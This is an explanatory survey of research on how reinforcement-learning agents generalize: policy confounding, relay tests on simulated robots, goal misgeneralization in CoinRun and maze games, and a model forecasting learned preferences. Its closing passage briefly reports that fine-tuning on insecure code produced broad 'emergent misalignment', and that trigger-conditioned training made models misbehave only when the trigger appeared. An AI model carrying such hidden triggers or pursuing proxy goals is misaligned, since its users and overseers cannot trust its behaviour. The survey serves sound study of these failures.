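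Suau and colleagues define policy confounding by comparing observation with intervention. When the agent's own policy has brought it to cell 6, moving right almost always earns a reward of 1, but when an experimenter puts it there, moving right earns 1 only if the agent also has the key. The policy confounds a representation (the set of variables the network uses) if those variables give different predictions in the two cases. The researchers prove that this happens whenever an agent needs fewer variables on its own trajectories than in the full environment.

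A lookup table avoids the problem, because visits with the key never change its separate entry for cell 6 without the key.

Key2Door is one of the few cases in which we can predict the action as well as the failure. A network that ignores the key will take the same action in cell 6 whether or not the agent has it. To test whether a network ignores a variable, we can change only that variable and compare the outputs. Suau and colleagues did this with the colored signal in their maze. After 10,000 training steps, changing the signal had a large effect on the policy in the top right cell, close to the goals. By 100,000 steps this effect had vanished, while the effect at the start of the maze had grown. But the method requires knowing which variable to change, and outside a gridworld there may be thousands of candidates.

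### Which agents were affected

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three gridworlds using either proximal policy optimization (PPO) or a deep Q-network (DQN). PPO is a policy gradient method that learns only from recent trajectories. DQN estimates the value of each action and learns from a store of past experience, the *replay buffer*, so its training data come from many earlier versions of the policy.

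The third gridworld, Diversion, shows that policy confounding does not require hidden information. The agent always observes its row and column, but its preferred route stays in the top row, so it can ignore which row it is in. In the test, an obstacle forces it into the bottom row.

In all three gridworlds, PPO's return in the test version rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on one route. More training therefore made the agent worse in unfamiliar states while its training score stayed high. DQN performed optimally in the test versions long after it had converged, but this depended on its settings, as the results for the maze show:

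| Agent in the maze | When ice pushes it off its path |
|---|---|
| PPO | gets worse as it settles on a route |
| PPO, 20% of actions replaced at random | stays good |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 experiences | stays good |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 experiences | gets worse |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000, exploring 10% of the time | stays good |

In Key2Door, random noise was not always enough, and the follow-up suggests a reason. The agent has two possible actions, so replacing 20% of its moves with random ones makes about 10% of its moves wrong. At that rate, it still has the key on nearly every visit to cell 6. Noise makes the trajectories more varied, but it helps only if it breaks the correlation the policy relies on.

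Someone who knows the algorithm, the buffer size and the exploration rate can make a reasonable guess about which agents will fail once they leave their usual path. But Suau and colleagues designed these gridworlds to expose the problem, and they leave open how common it is in realistic tasks.

### Rare mistakes and the advantage function

The 2025 follow-up examines two ways to estimate the policy gradient from sampled moves. A program can weight each move by its expected return, Q, or by its advantage, which is Q minus the average value of the state. The exact gradient is the same either way, but estimates from small samples can differ a lot.

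In Key2Door, moving right from cell 6 has a Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it. With Q as the weight, every successful move to the door reinforces "right", while the same move without the key has a weight of zero and corrects nothing. The table shows the advantages of the same two moves when the average value depends only on the cell:

| Chance of taking the best action | Advantage of "right" with the key | Advantage of "right" without the key |
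|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the last row, one mistake counts for more than 150 correct moves. *Breaking Habits* derives the general rule:

Adv(s,a) = (1 − p) · [Q(s,a) − Q̃]

Here p is the probability of this state and action among those that the value function does not distinguish, and Q̃ is the average Q of the others. Each sample counts less when its combination of state and action is more common, which reduces the pressure to ignore the key.

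The paper tests this with PPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, in the same three gridworlds, with ten runs per setting. Agents trained with Q did well in the training versions and poorly in the test versions, while those trained with advantages did well in both. Larger batches helped the Q-trained agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the maze.

The PPO agents in the 2023 experiments failed even though they used advantages, and *Breaking Habits* suggests that normalization was responsible. Most PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the difference in weight between common and rare moves. Agents failed the Key2Door test with this rescaling and passed without it. Two training recipes that both list "PPO with advantages" can therefore produce opposite behavior next to the door if only one of them normalizes,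 a detail that a short description might omit.

The explanation is not fully settled. In the maze, the agents trained with advantages also kept using a variety of routes, while the Q-trained agents settled on one per signal. Visiting more varied states may have protected them, apart from any change in how much each sample counted. The theorem also assumes that the program estimates Q at least partly from complete trajectories, not solely from a network that may itself ignore the key. *Breaking Habits* draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

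### Taking over from another agent

Robot simulations provide a harder test. Witty and colleagues had proposed placing an agent in a state from the middle of another agent's trajectory, and Lan and colleagues did this on a large scale. They trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, with ten independent training runs for each combination of robot and algorithm. Each agent then took over partway through the trajectories of the other agents, which Lan and colleagues call strangers. The researchers sampled states only from the strangers' better trajectories, and the strangers rarely failed from those states, so success was possible from them.

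The table shows how often the simulator ended the run, usually because the robot had fallen. The first number in each cell is the agents' failure rate when continuing from their own states, and the second is their failure rate when continuing from the states of other agents trained with the same algorithm. SAC and TD3 are standard methods that, like DQN, learn from a replay buffer.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
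|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (two legs) | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
| Walker2d (two legs, moves in a plane) | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% |

Both the robot and the algorithm help predict whether a policy will fail in unfamiliar states. PPO did worst on three of the robots, which fits the finding that policy confounding affects methods with a replay buffer less. On the four-legged Ant, however, PPO did better than TD3, and every method did fairly well. A four-legged robot rarely tips over, so inaccurate actions in unfamiliar states do less harm, whereas small errors can compound on a two-legged robot.

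These averages hide wide differences between pairs of agents. For SAC on the Humanoid, the average was 38%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Someone who knew only the robot and the algorithm could predict that trouble was likely, but not whether a particular agent could take over from another.

Videos of the Humanoid suggest why. Each SAC agent keeps its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differs between agents. An agent that takes over has to return the robot to its own posture without falling. Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, because an agent that always runs the same way can memorize actions for its own posture. But the failures could also come from ordinary extrapolation errors in an unstable system, and Lan and colleagues' tests do not distinguish between the two explanations.

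The agents' own value estimates partly predicted failure. When SAC agents took over the Humanoid from other SAC agents, their estimates averaged 103 in states from which they went on to fail and 305 in states from which they succeeded, compared with 590 in their own states. The estimates were thus lower even in unfamiliar states that the agents could handle, where their actual return was almost as high as the other agents'. On the Hopper, the averages for failure and success were 337 and 355, too close to be of much use. A low estimate can at best help identify a dangerous state, not predict what the robot will do there.

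Lan and colleagues then added states from other agents' trajectories to the starting states used in training. With states from 16 other agents, SAC's failure rate on the Humanoid dropped from 38% to 13%. With states from only one, it rose to 56%, possibly because the trained agent overfitted to the other agent's trajectories. A small increase in the variety of starting states therefore does not always help.

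Training 16 extra agents takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried restarting an agent from states in its own earlier trajectories. Restarting from randomly chosen old states reduced the failure rate to 20%. Drawing five old states each time and restarting from the one with the lowest value estimate reduced it to 6%, without lowering ordinary performance. The agent had never trained from other agents' states, so practice in states it had stopped visiting carried over to states it had never visited.

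### Training from more reachable states

The agent could have reached the states in a relay test if it had followed a different policy. Weltevrede and colleagues ask whether training on more reachable states also helps in states that no policy could have reached from the starting states used in training.

In one illustration, an agent starts at the end of one of four arms of a cross and has to move to the center. Each of the four training environments has its own background color and its own starting arm. An agent that always takes the shortest path encounters only four of the 16 combinations of color and arm, in which the color perfectly predicts the correct action. An agent that also trains from the other arms encounters every color with every correct action, so it has to use its position instead. PPO solved all four training environments but failed when the background was white, a color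 absent from training. Adding the other reachable states to training made success on white possible.

In linear control, a controller learned nothing about directions it never visited. Here the policy never sees a white background in training, but it can still behave well with one because training on the additional states teaches it to ignore the background color.

Simply exploring more is not the best way to collect those states, because an exploring agent often takes actions that its policy would not take. Its estimates of what the policy would earn from the new states can therefore be wrong. When Weltevrede and colleagues added some random moves to a DQN agent's replay buffer, the agent performed slightly better in new environments, but its value estimates became less accurate.

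Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then starts the task from the state it has reached and learns only from what happens afterward, so it practices solving the task from new states instead of merely passing through them. The researchers tested Explore-Go in the four-room grid, using 200 environments for training and 200 unreachable ones for testing. It improved test performance for both DQN and PPO, although PPO's training performance got worse. An alternative that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the possible states and actions, but had larger value errors and did worse on the test environments.

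The agent that had explored more did worse, so coverage alone is a poor basis for forecasting. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the effects of coverage and accuracy. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular place. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports improvement in some but not all of the computer-generated games in Procgen.

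### From small problems to large ones

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, trained policies on small planning puzzles and tested them on larger ones. Their network processes objects and the relations between them, so it accepts a puzzle with any number of objects. In one domain, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. A policy trained with at most nine balls solved all 20 test puzzles with 12 to 50 balls.

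As with Explore-Go, varied starting states helped. Training on single steps from states drawn uniformly from the whole puzzle worked better than following the policy for 4 to 14 steps at a time. With the better of the two training methods, always taking the most probable step solved 193 of 220 test puzzles. Most of the failures were in four of the ten domains, and Ståhlberg and colleagues traced them to specific causes.

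In a package delivery domain, the policy solved only 8 of 22 puzzles. Its architecture cannot represent whether a vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city. After the researchers added this fact to the input and changed the objective to favor reaching the goal over finding the shortest plan, the policy solved every puzzle. In another domain, where the agent has to collect rewards scattered across a grid, the 30-layer network cannot compute paths longer than 30 steps, so the agent could not head for rewards farther away. A forecaster could identify both problems from the architecture before training.

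The policies also failed in a domain where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts, when there were more spanners or nuts than in training. The network can represent everything needed there, so this failure had a different cause. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that training rarely sampled dead ends, because a version that calculated the exact value of every state solved all the tests.

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theory of when such transfer is possible. They assume that the agent sorts its histories of actions and observations into a limited number of *abstract states*, and treats all histories in the same abstract state alike. They then prove a bound on how much return the agent loses in a test task compared with the best policy:

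loss ≤ (approximation error + estimation error) / (1 − γ)

The approximation error is large if the agent groups together histories that should be treated differently. The estimation error is large if the same abstract states behave differently in training and in the test task. The bound includes each error twice, weighting states once by how often the best policy visits them in the test task and once by how often the learned policy does.

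This weighting helps explain what happens in Key2Door. Merging "cell 6 with the key" and "cell 6 without it" adds almost nothing to the error when we weight it by visits during training, but adds a lot when the test begins in cell 6 without the key. The weighting also makes the bound less useful for forecasting, because calculating the bound requires knowing which states the learned policy will visit in the test.

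Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate the theory with the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. After each move, the agent learns only whether it got closer to the goal. It starts at most three steps from the goal in training and 50 steps away in the main test. The researchers computed a table that lists good actions for each sequence of the last few moves and observations, rather than training a network. If a sequence is missing from the table, the agent moves at random.

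Sequences of one or two steps were too short to indicate the direction of the goal, and four steps worked much better. Performance fell again with longer sequences because the agent met more that were not in the table. A forecaster can tell exactly where the agent will have trouble, but not which action it will take there, because it acts randomly. Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that a small set of abstract states is necessary for transfer to larger tasks, but an agent can also lump too much together, as it did in Key2Door. Their paper does not provide a method for learning the right set.

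They also argue that some test tasks differ too much from training for any learning algorithm to solve. Even with unlimited data and computing power, an agent learns only to solve the training task, and knowing long division, for example, may not help it navigate. In a smaller example, an agent moves through a corridor with the goal in the middle, and a sign at the start points toward the goal. An agent that trains on both sides of the goal can learn to follow the sign from any distance, but one that trains on only one side never learns what the sign on the other side means.

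A better algorithm would not solve this. Suppose there is a second corridor in which the unfamiliar sign points away from the goal. If the sign never appears in training, training is identical in both corridors, so any algorithm has the same chance of producing a given policy in each. A policy that follows the sign succeeds in one corridor and fails in the other, so no algorithm works in every such case. A particular agent may still succeed in the real corridor if its inductive bias happens to fit, for instance because it learned about arrows in earlier training.

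## Experiments on which goal carries over

In the robot's corridor, the rewards could not determine whether training would produce "go east" or "shortest way to the dock". Researchers have tested which goal agents pursue when two such goals require different actions, and whether anyone can predict it.

### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on the game CoinRun with the coin always next to the wall at the right end of the level. In the test, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They touched the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, so it still had some influence on their behavior.

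The researchers also adapted two maze games to produce similar conflicts:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the corner |
| Goal is a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys open chests, only chests earn reward, twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

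Here the level designer creates the misleading correlation, whereas in policy confounding the agent's own habits create it. For example, keys were scarce in training, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, half of them were useless. The agent collected them anyway, and sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown on screen as its inventory.

To tell a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ:

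p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

A "device" is a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without pursuing a goal, and η is the prior probability assigned to each goal or device. Under the formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the test return is low but p_agent is on average larger than p_device. On scripted trajectories in a small gridworld, the probability of the "agent" explanation was 99.99% for paths that led to the goal's old location and 7% for aimless wandering. In larger environments, the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and it is hard to choose a sensible list of possible goals.

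The same behavior can also fit several goals. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall that the coin always stood beside, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. PPO also trains a critic, whose estimate of the return was highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

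### How many counterexamples are enough?

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, and larger shares helped more. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear from one square to a block 16 squares wide. Agents found cheese elsewhere more often as the region grew, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

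Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much smaller shares of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. They used three gridworlds: one where the cheese is usually in a corner, one where it is usually on a dish, and a version of the game with keys and chests. When training drew levels at random, agents pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing ones, though about 1% was enough in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, and the share of distinguishing levels is not enough on its own to predict which goal an agent will learn.

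### An objective that rules out the failure

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove what two training objectives allow. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a *proxy goal*, such as reaching the corner. Ordinary training aims to maximize the average return, but in practice it stops at a policy within ε of the maximum. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at that policy.

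Distinguishing levels may be much more common after training. If they make up a share β, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C in each of them, the theorem guarantees that some policy acceptable in training loses more than βC. With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, this loss exceeds 0.45. Whether training is likely to find such a policy depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not model.

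The other objective uses *regret*, which is the best achievable return in a level minus the policy's return there. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is largest, and training minimizes this worst case. Since the policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy can in principle act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is at most ε, its average return is within ε of the best achievable on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. The objective is then enough to predict near-optimal behavior, much as a penalty on actions removed the ambiguity in some linear control problems.

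The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the reward is correct even in strange levels. It also requires the adversary to maximize regret rather than minimize return. An adversary that minimizes return may concentrate on levels where no policy can do well, and training on those levels does little to discourage the proxy.

Existing methods approximate the adversary by keeping a collection of levels with high estimated regret. Prioritized level replay draws candidate levels at random and keeps those with the highest regret. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also edits levels to create new ones. When 1% of levels in the corner game were distinguishing levels, all the regret-based methods trained agents to go to the cheese, and ordinary training did not. When ACCEL had access to the exact best return for each level, it trained agents to do so at every nonzero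 share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

Usually nobody knows the best possible return. A trainer can substitute the highest return that any earlier attempt achieved, but ACCEL did worse with that estimate than ordinary training did in the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely achieved a high return in the distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimated regret there was too low for the adversary to choose those levels. When training supplied no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could avoid the failure only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

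### Several goals in one agent

Some of these agents go to the corner only some of the time. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which was trained with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and occasionally to neither.

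Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes that contain a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression predicted 82.4% of held-out mazes correctly from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
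- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was more likely to take the cheese when the distances were shorter, both in steps and in a straight line through walls. If the agent only discounted delayed rewards, the straight-line distances would not matter. According to the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the agent made a detour of four squares for cheese in one maze but ignored cheese in another that required a detour of only two squares but was further from the corner.

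The distances are correlated, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Peli Grietzer, a co-author of the paper, examined this in a follow-up post with 5,239 mazes. Editing mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese, while keeping the straight-line distances the same, made the agent less likely to turn toward the cheese, which supports the effect of steps. The evidence for the straight-line distance from the decision square is weaker, because leaving it out of the regression made no difference in a second batch of runs. Adding further distances raised the accuracy to about 84%, but their apparent effects often switched between positive and negative depending on which other distances the regression included.

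In a comment below the blog post, a reader argues that inductive bias does more here than break ties between policies with equal reward. Going to the top right block does not itself earn a reward, because the agent still has to find the cheese within it. The commenter argues that if reward had taken strict priority, the agent would always go to the cheese. But a policy that heads for the corner from far away and goes to the cheese once it is close also earns nearly the full reward in training. The agent's behavior is therefore compatible with tie-breaking among successful policies, as long as those include policies that switch goals.

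### What readers predicted

Before these results came out, project leader Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, invited outsiders to predict them. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner described the architecture, the algorithm, the reward, the range of maze sizes and the 5-by-5 block, then asked what the agent would do when the cheese was elsewhere. The exercise is an early test of human forecasts based on little more than the training setup.

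Several readers correctly expected the agent to go to the corner in some cases and to nearby cheese in others. One expected the chance of taking the cheese to fall with its distance from the top right block, which is close to the strongest effect the researchers found. Readers did less well at predicting how the agent would switch between the two. Some expected a threshold in distance or maze size, but Grietzer found that the influence of distance was fairly smooth.

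One reader gave probabilities for individual factors. The question was whether shortening each distance would make the agent more likely to take the cheese, after accounting for the others. Grietzer's regressions provide a rough check:

| Distance | Reader's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, in steps | 92% | No, the effect reversed |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 90% | Yes |
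| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 73% | Yes |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | Probably, but weak evidence |
| Decision square to corner, straight line | 35% | No |
| Decision square to corner, in steps | 32% | No |

The reader's ranking was good apart from one clear miss. Correlations among the factors partly explain the miss, since the number of steps from cheese to corner does predict the agent's choice when it is the only factor in the regression.

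Readers agreed much less about how to describe the agent as a whole. Four estimated the probability that it planned toward a single objective, at 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. Mini and colleagues concluded that it had several goals that depended on the context. As one reader remarked, these answers depend on definitions as well as expectations.

Only a handful of people took part, and one of them had already talked to the team about its results. The post also included no question about how often the agent would reach the cheese, so the answers cannot show whether anyone could have anticipated the 71.4%.

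### Colored shapes in a maze

Brown and Young's experiments come closest so far to directly testing forecasts made from a training recipe. Their agents see an 8-by-8 maze as an image and move one cell at a time. Reaching the goal object earns 1 point and ends the episode, while each move that doesn't reach it loses 0.1 points. Episodes last at most 200 steps, and each uses a new maze in which every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall.

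The goal has one of three colors (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Each agent trains with PPO on one goal for 3 million steps, and many then train on a second goal for 3 million more. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals, then copied each agent and trained the copies on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. They omitted blue in the second stage because the network receives red and blue through separate but equivalent color channels. Another 190 agents trained with a *distractor*, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298 agents.

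The tests add the color green and two shapes that no agent met in training, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colors and six shapes make 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Brown and Young use "prefers" to mean only that an agent reaches one object first more often than the other.

To test whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent, using the Elo method that ranks chess players. The difference between two objects' scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs, then used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

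The scores come from watching the same agent choose between other objects, so this high accuracy shows that its choices were mostly coherent, not that anyone could have predicted them before training.

### Which features carried over

With the scores averaged by feature, Brown and Young found several patterns among the agents trained without distractors.

Shape generally influenced generalization more than color did. Of the features, the cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

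Langosco and colleagues' agent also favored color over shape when it chose the yellow gem over the red line. "Networks prefer shape" is therefore a poor basis for a forecast about a particular pair of features. A forecaster has to estimate the strength of each feature from measurements on similar networks.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although the later training never rewarded it for reaching either. Agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more kinds of objects afterward.

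When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new feature remained weak. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, the agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. When the goals had no feature in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

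Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. If a bell already predicts food, an animal learns little about a light that later appears together with the bell. Brown and Young's method for predicting their agents' behavior resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic mathematical account of such learning.

### Latent policy gradients

The method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a vector w of ten numbers and simulates how training would change w. The vector has as many numbers as there are features (four colors and six shapes).

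The model describes an object by a vector φ, which has a one for each feature the object has and zeros elsewhere. The object's value is

v = φ · Sw

The *saliency matrix* S determines how fast each feature gains value. It also allows for confusion between features, so training on one can raise or lower the value of another. If S is the identity matrix, w lists the value of each feature, and an object's value is the value of its color plus the value of its shape.

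In a maze with objects A and B, a softmax converts the values into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(v_A) / [exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, an outcome with a fixed value of zero.

To predict what a recipe will produce, the model starts with all the entries of w equal and takes 100 steps of gradient ascent for each training stage, in the same order as the real stages. It maximizes

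J = p + τ h(p)

where p is the modeled probability of reaching the goal and h(p) is the entropy of that success or failure. The entropy term keeps p from approaching 100%. Each stage begins with the w that the previous one produced.

Without a distractor, the gradient is

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

where v is the value of the goal. All the factors before Sᵀφ are ordinary numbers, so w can only move along the direction Sᵀφ. It stops when v reaches 1/τ, the target value. The final result of a stage is then

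w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

The vectors w that give the goal exactly its target value form a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a plane in ten dimensions, and the formula moves w to the nearest point on it. Each training stage in the model therefore makes the smallest change to w that gives the new goal its target value. Gradient descent in linear regression has a similar bias. Reinforcement learning on language models also seems to stay close to the original policy, though there closeness is measured by the probabilities of answers. A distractor adds a second component to the gradient, which lowers the distractor's value, so the update is no longer a simple projection.

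### A worked example

In an idealized example, S is the identity matrix, w starts at zero and the target value is 2. The agent trains on a red cross and then on a red plus.

The red cross starts with a value of zero, so its value has to rise by 2. The smallest change divides this equally between red and cross, giving each a value of 1. When the second stage begins, the red plus already has a value of 1 because it is red. Its value has to rise by only 1 more, so the smallest change adds 0.5 to red and 0.5 to plus.

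| Training | Red | Cross | Plus | Value of red cross | Value of red plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red plus only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

After both stages, the model assigns a higher value to the red cross than to its latest goal, the red plus. In a maze with both, the softmax gives a 59% chance of reaching the cross first, 36% for the plus and 5% for neither. The agent never encountered a cross while training on the plus, so nothing lowered the value of that shape, and the extra value of red adds to the value of both objects.

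The example shows all three effects of earlier training. The cross keeps its value, the shared color becomes stronger, and the plus gains only half the value it would have gained without the earlier stage. If the stages are reversed, the red plus ends up with the higher value. If the agent instead trains on a blue cross and a red plus, all four features end up with a value of 1 in either order, so the model also reproduces the lack of strong order effects between unrelated goals.

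The real agents are less tidy. Brown and Young's fitted τ of about 0.70 corresponds to a target value of 1.43, which means reaching a lone goal about 81% of the time. The fitted S also differs considerably from the identity matrix. Starting from w = 0, we can use it to calculate how a goal's value divides between its color and its shape after one stage:

| Training goal | Share due to color | Share due to shape |
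|---|---|---|
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |

The calculation reproduces the contrast between the agents trained on a red cross and on a red diamond. S also captures less obvious connections. For example, training on diamonds raises the modeled value of circles, and training on crosses lowers the modeled value of rings. These connections let the model make predictions about shapes the agents never saw in training.

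### How accurate the forecasts are

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the behavior of all the agents at once: τ, the starting value of w, and the 55 adjustable entries of S. Because all the agents share these numbers, the model can predict a new agent's behavior from its recipe.

They compared the full model with simplified versions. The *order-blind* version treats all of an agent's goals as if it had trained on them simultaneously. The version without confusion sets every entry of S outside the diagonal to zero, and the *memoryless* version uses only the last stage. The table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed outcomes, so lower is better:

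| Model | Held-out recipes | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order-blind | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Memoryless | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The last two columns are the most interesting for forecasting because they test kinds of training that the fit did not include. Data from single-goal agents were enough to make useful predictions about two-goal agents, and the error for agents with distractors was close to the error on held-out recipes overall.

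The full model beats the order-blind version on held-out recipes by less than the standard error of about 0.003. Brown and Young acknowledge that order explains only a small part of the variation in preferences and that their model may not describe its effect correctly. The difference is larger when the model is fitted only to single-stage training, where simulating the stages in order reduces the error from 0.202 to 0.185. Knowing both goals clearly helps, while knowing which came first adds much less on average, though it may matter a great deal for pairs of goals that share a feature.

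Excluding near-ties, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs when it predicted all three outcomes, and in 79.0% when the outcome "neither" was removed and the other two were rescaled. The memoryless version reached 77.3% and 71.7%, respectively. These percentages come from a fit to the whole dataset, but overfitting is probably minor, since the KL divergence was almost the same on held-out recipes.

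Equal probabilities are a weak baseline. Most agents did not pursue most objects, so a forecast that used the average frequency of each outcome would presumably do better. Brown and Young do not report such a baseline. The comparison with the memoryless version is more informative, because many people would guess that an agent pursues whatever it was last trained to pursue.

To see how much the model could improve, they also fitted feature values directly to each agent's observed choices. This gave an error of 0.125, compared with 0.151 for the full model on the same data, so predicting the feature values perfectly would remove only about a sixth of the remaining error. Fitting a separate value for every object lowered the error to 0.092, which means that part of the error arises because an object's value is not simply the sum of the values of its color and shape. Adding terms for combinations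 of features did not improve the forecasts, but that version of the model left out most of the confusion between features.

### What the model needs to know

The forecaster needs data on many related agents but does not have to observe the agent being predicted. Brown and Young fitted S to agents with the same architecture, algorithm and mazes, so S reflects how this kind of network processes these images. They expect the general method to work with other architectures, but they tested only one network design, one algorithm, one type of task and at most two stages of training. Comparable data would be very expensive to collect for a large model that a company trains once.

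Each recipe was also run with only one random seed, so the experiment cannot show how much two agents with the same recipe would differ. Brown and Young argue that the many similar recipes partly make up for this. But each single-stage agent was the starting point for eight two-stage agents without distractors. An accident in its training could affect all of them, and when one was held out, some of the others would usually be in the data used for fitting. The error on held-out recipes may therefore be lower than it would be for agents trained entirely from new starting weights.

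The features are also easy to choose in the mazes, because the designers built every object from one color and one shape, and the model's vector φ lists exactly those features. Someone who described CoinRun levels only by the coin's position could not have distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall", however accurate the rest of the model was. For the cheese agent, the useful features were distances, which the researchers identified by watching videos of the trained agent. Anyone forecasting before training would have to choose the features without such videos, as the readers of TurnTrout's post tried to do.

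## Forecasting how fine-tuned language models generalize

For a language model, the state is the text it has received so far. In a chat, this is the developer's instructions (the *system prompt*) and the conversation. For an agent that uses software tools, the state also includes the results of its earlier actions. The policy turns this text into probabilities for what comes next.

Almost any text longer than a few sentences is a state that training never visited, so forecasters ask about kinds of states rather than individual ones. For example, they might ask how a model trained on medical questions will answer questions about home repairs, or how it will act when it has access to a company's email.

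Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Its example answers, like rewards, leave the model's behavior on other prompts underdetermined.

### A narrow flaw that spread

One surprising result in particular prompted researchers to work on forecasting. As Hunter, Terry and colleagues recount in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models began to misbehave in areas unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues named *emergent misalignment*. When insecure code appeared in the training data only alongside a trigger, the models later misbehaved only when the trigger was present. Good behavior can also spread. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites work in which training on specific positive traits made models behave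 better across a variety of tests.

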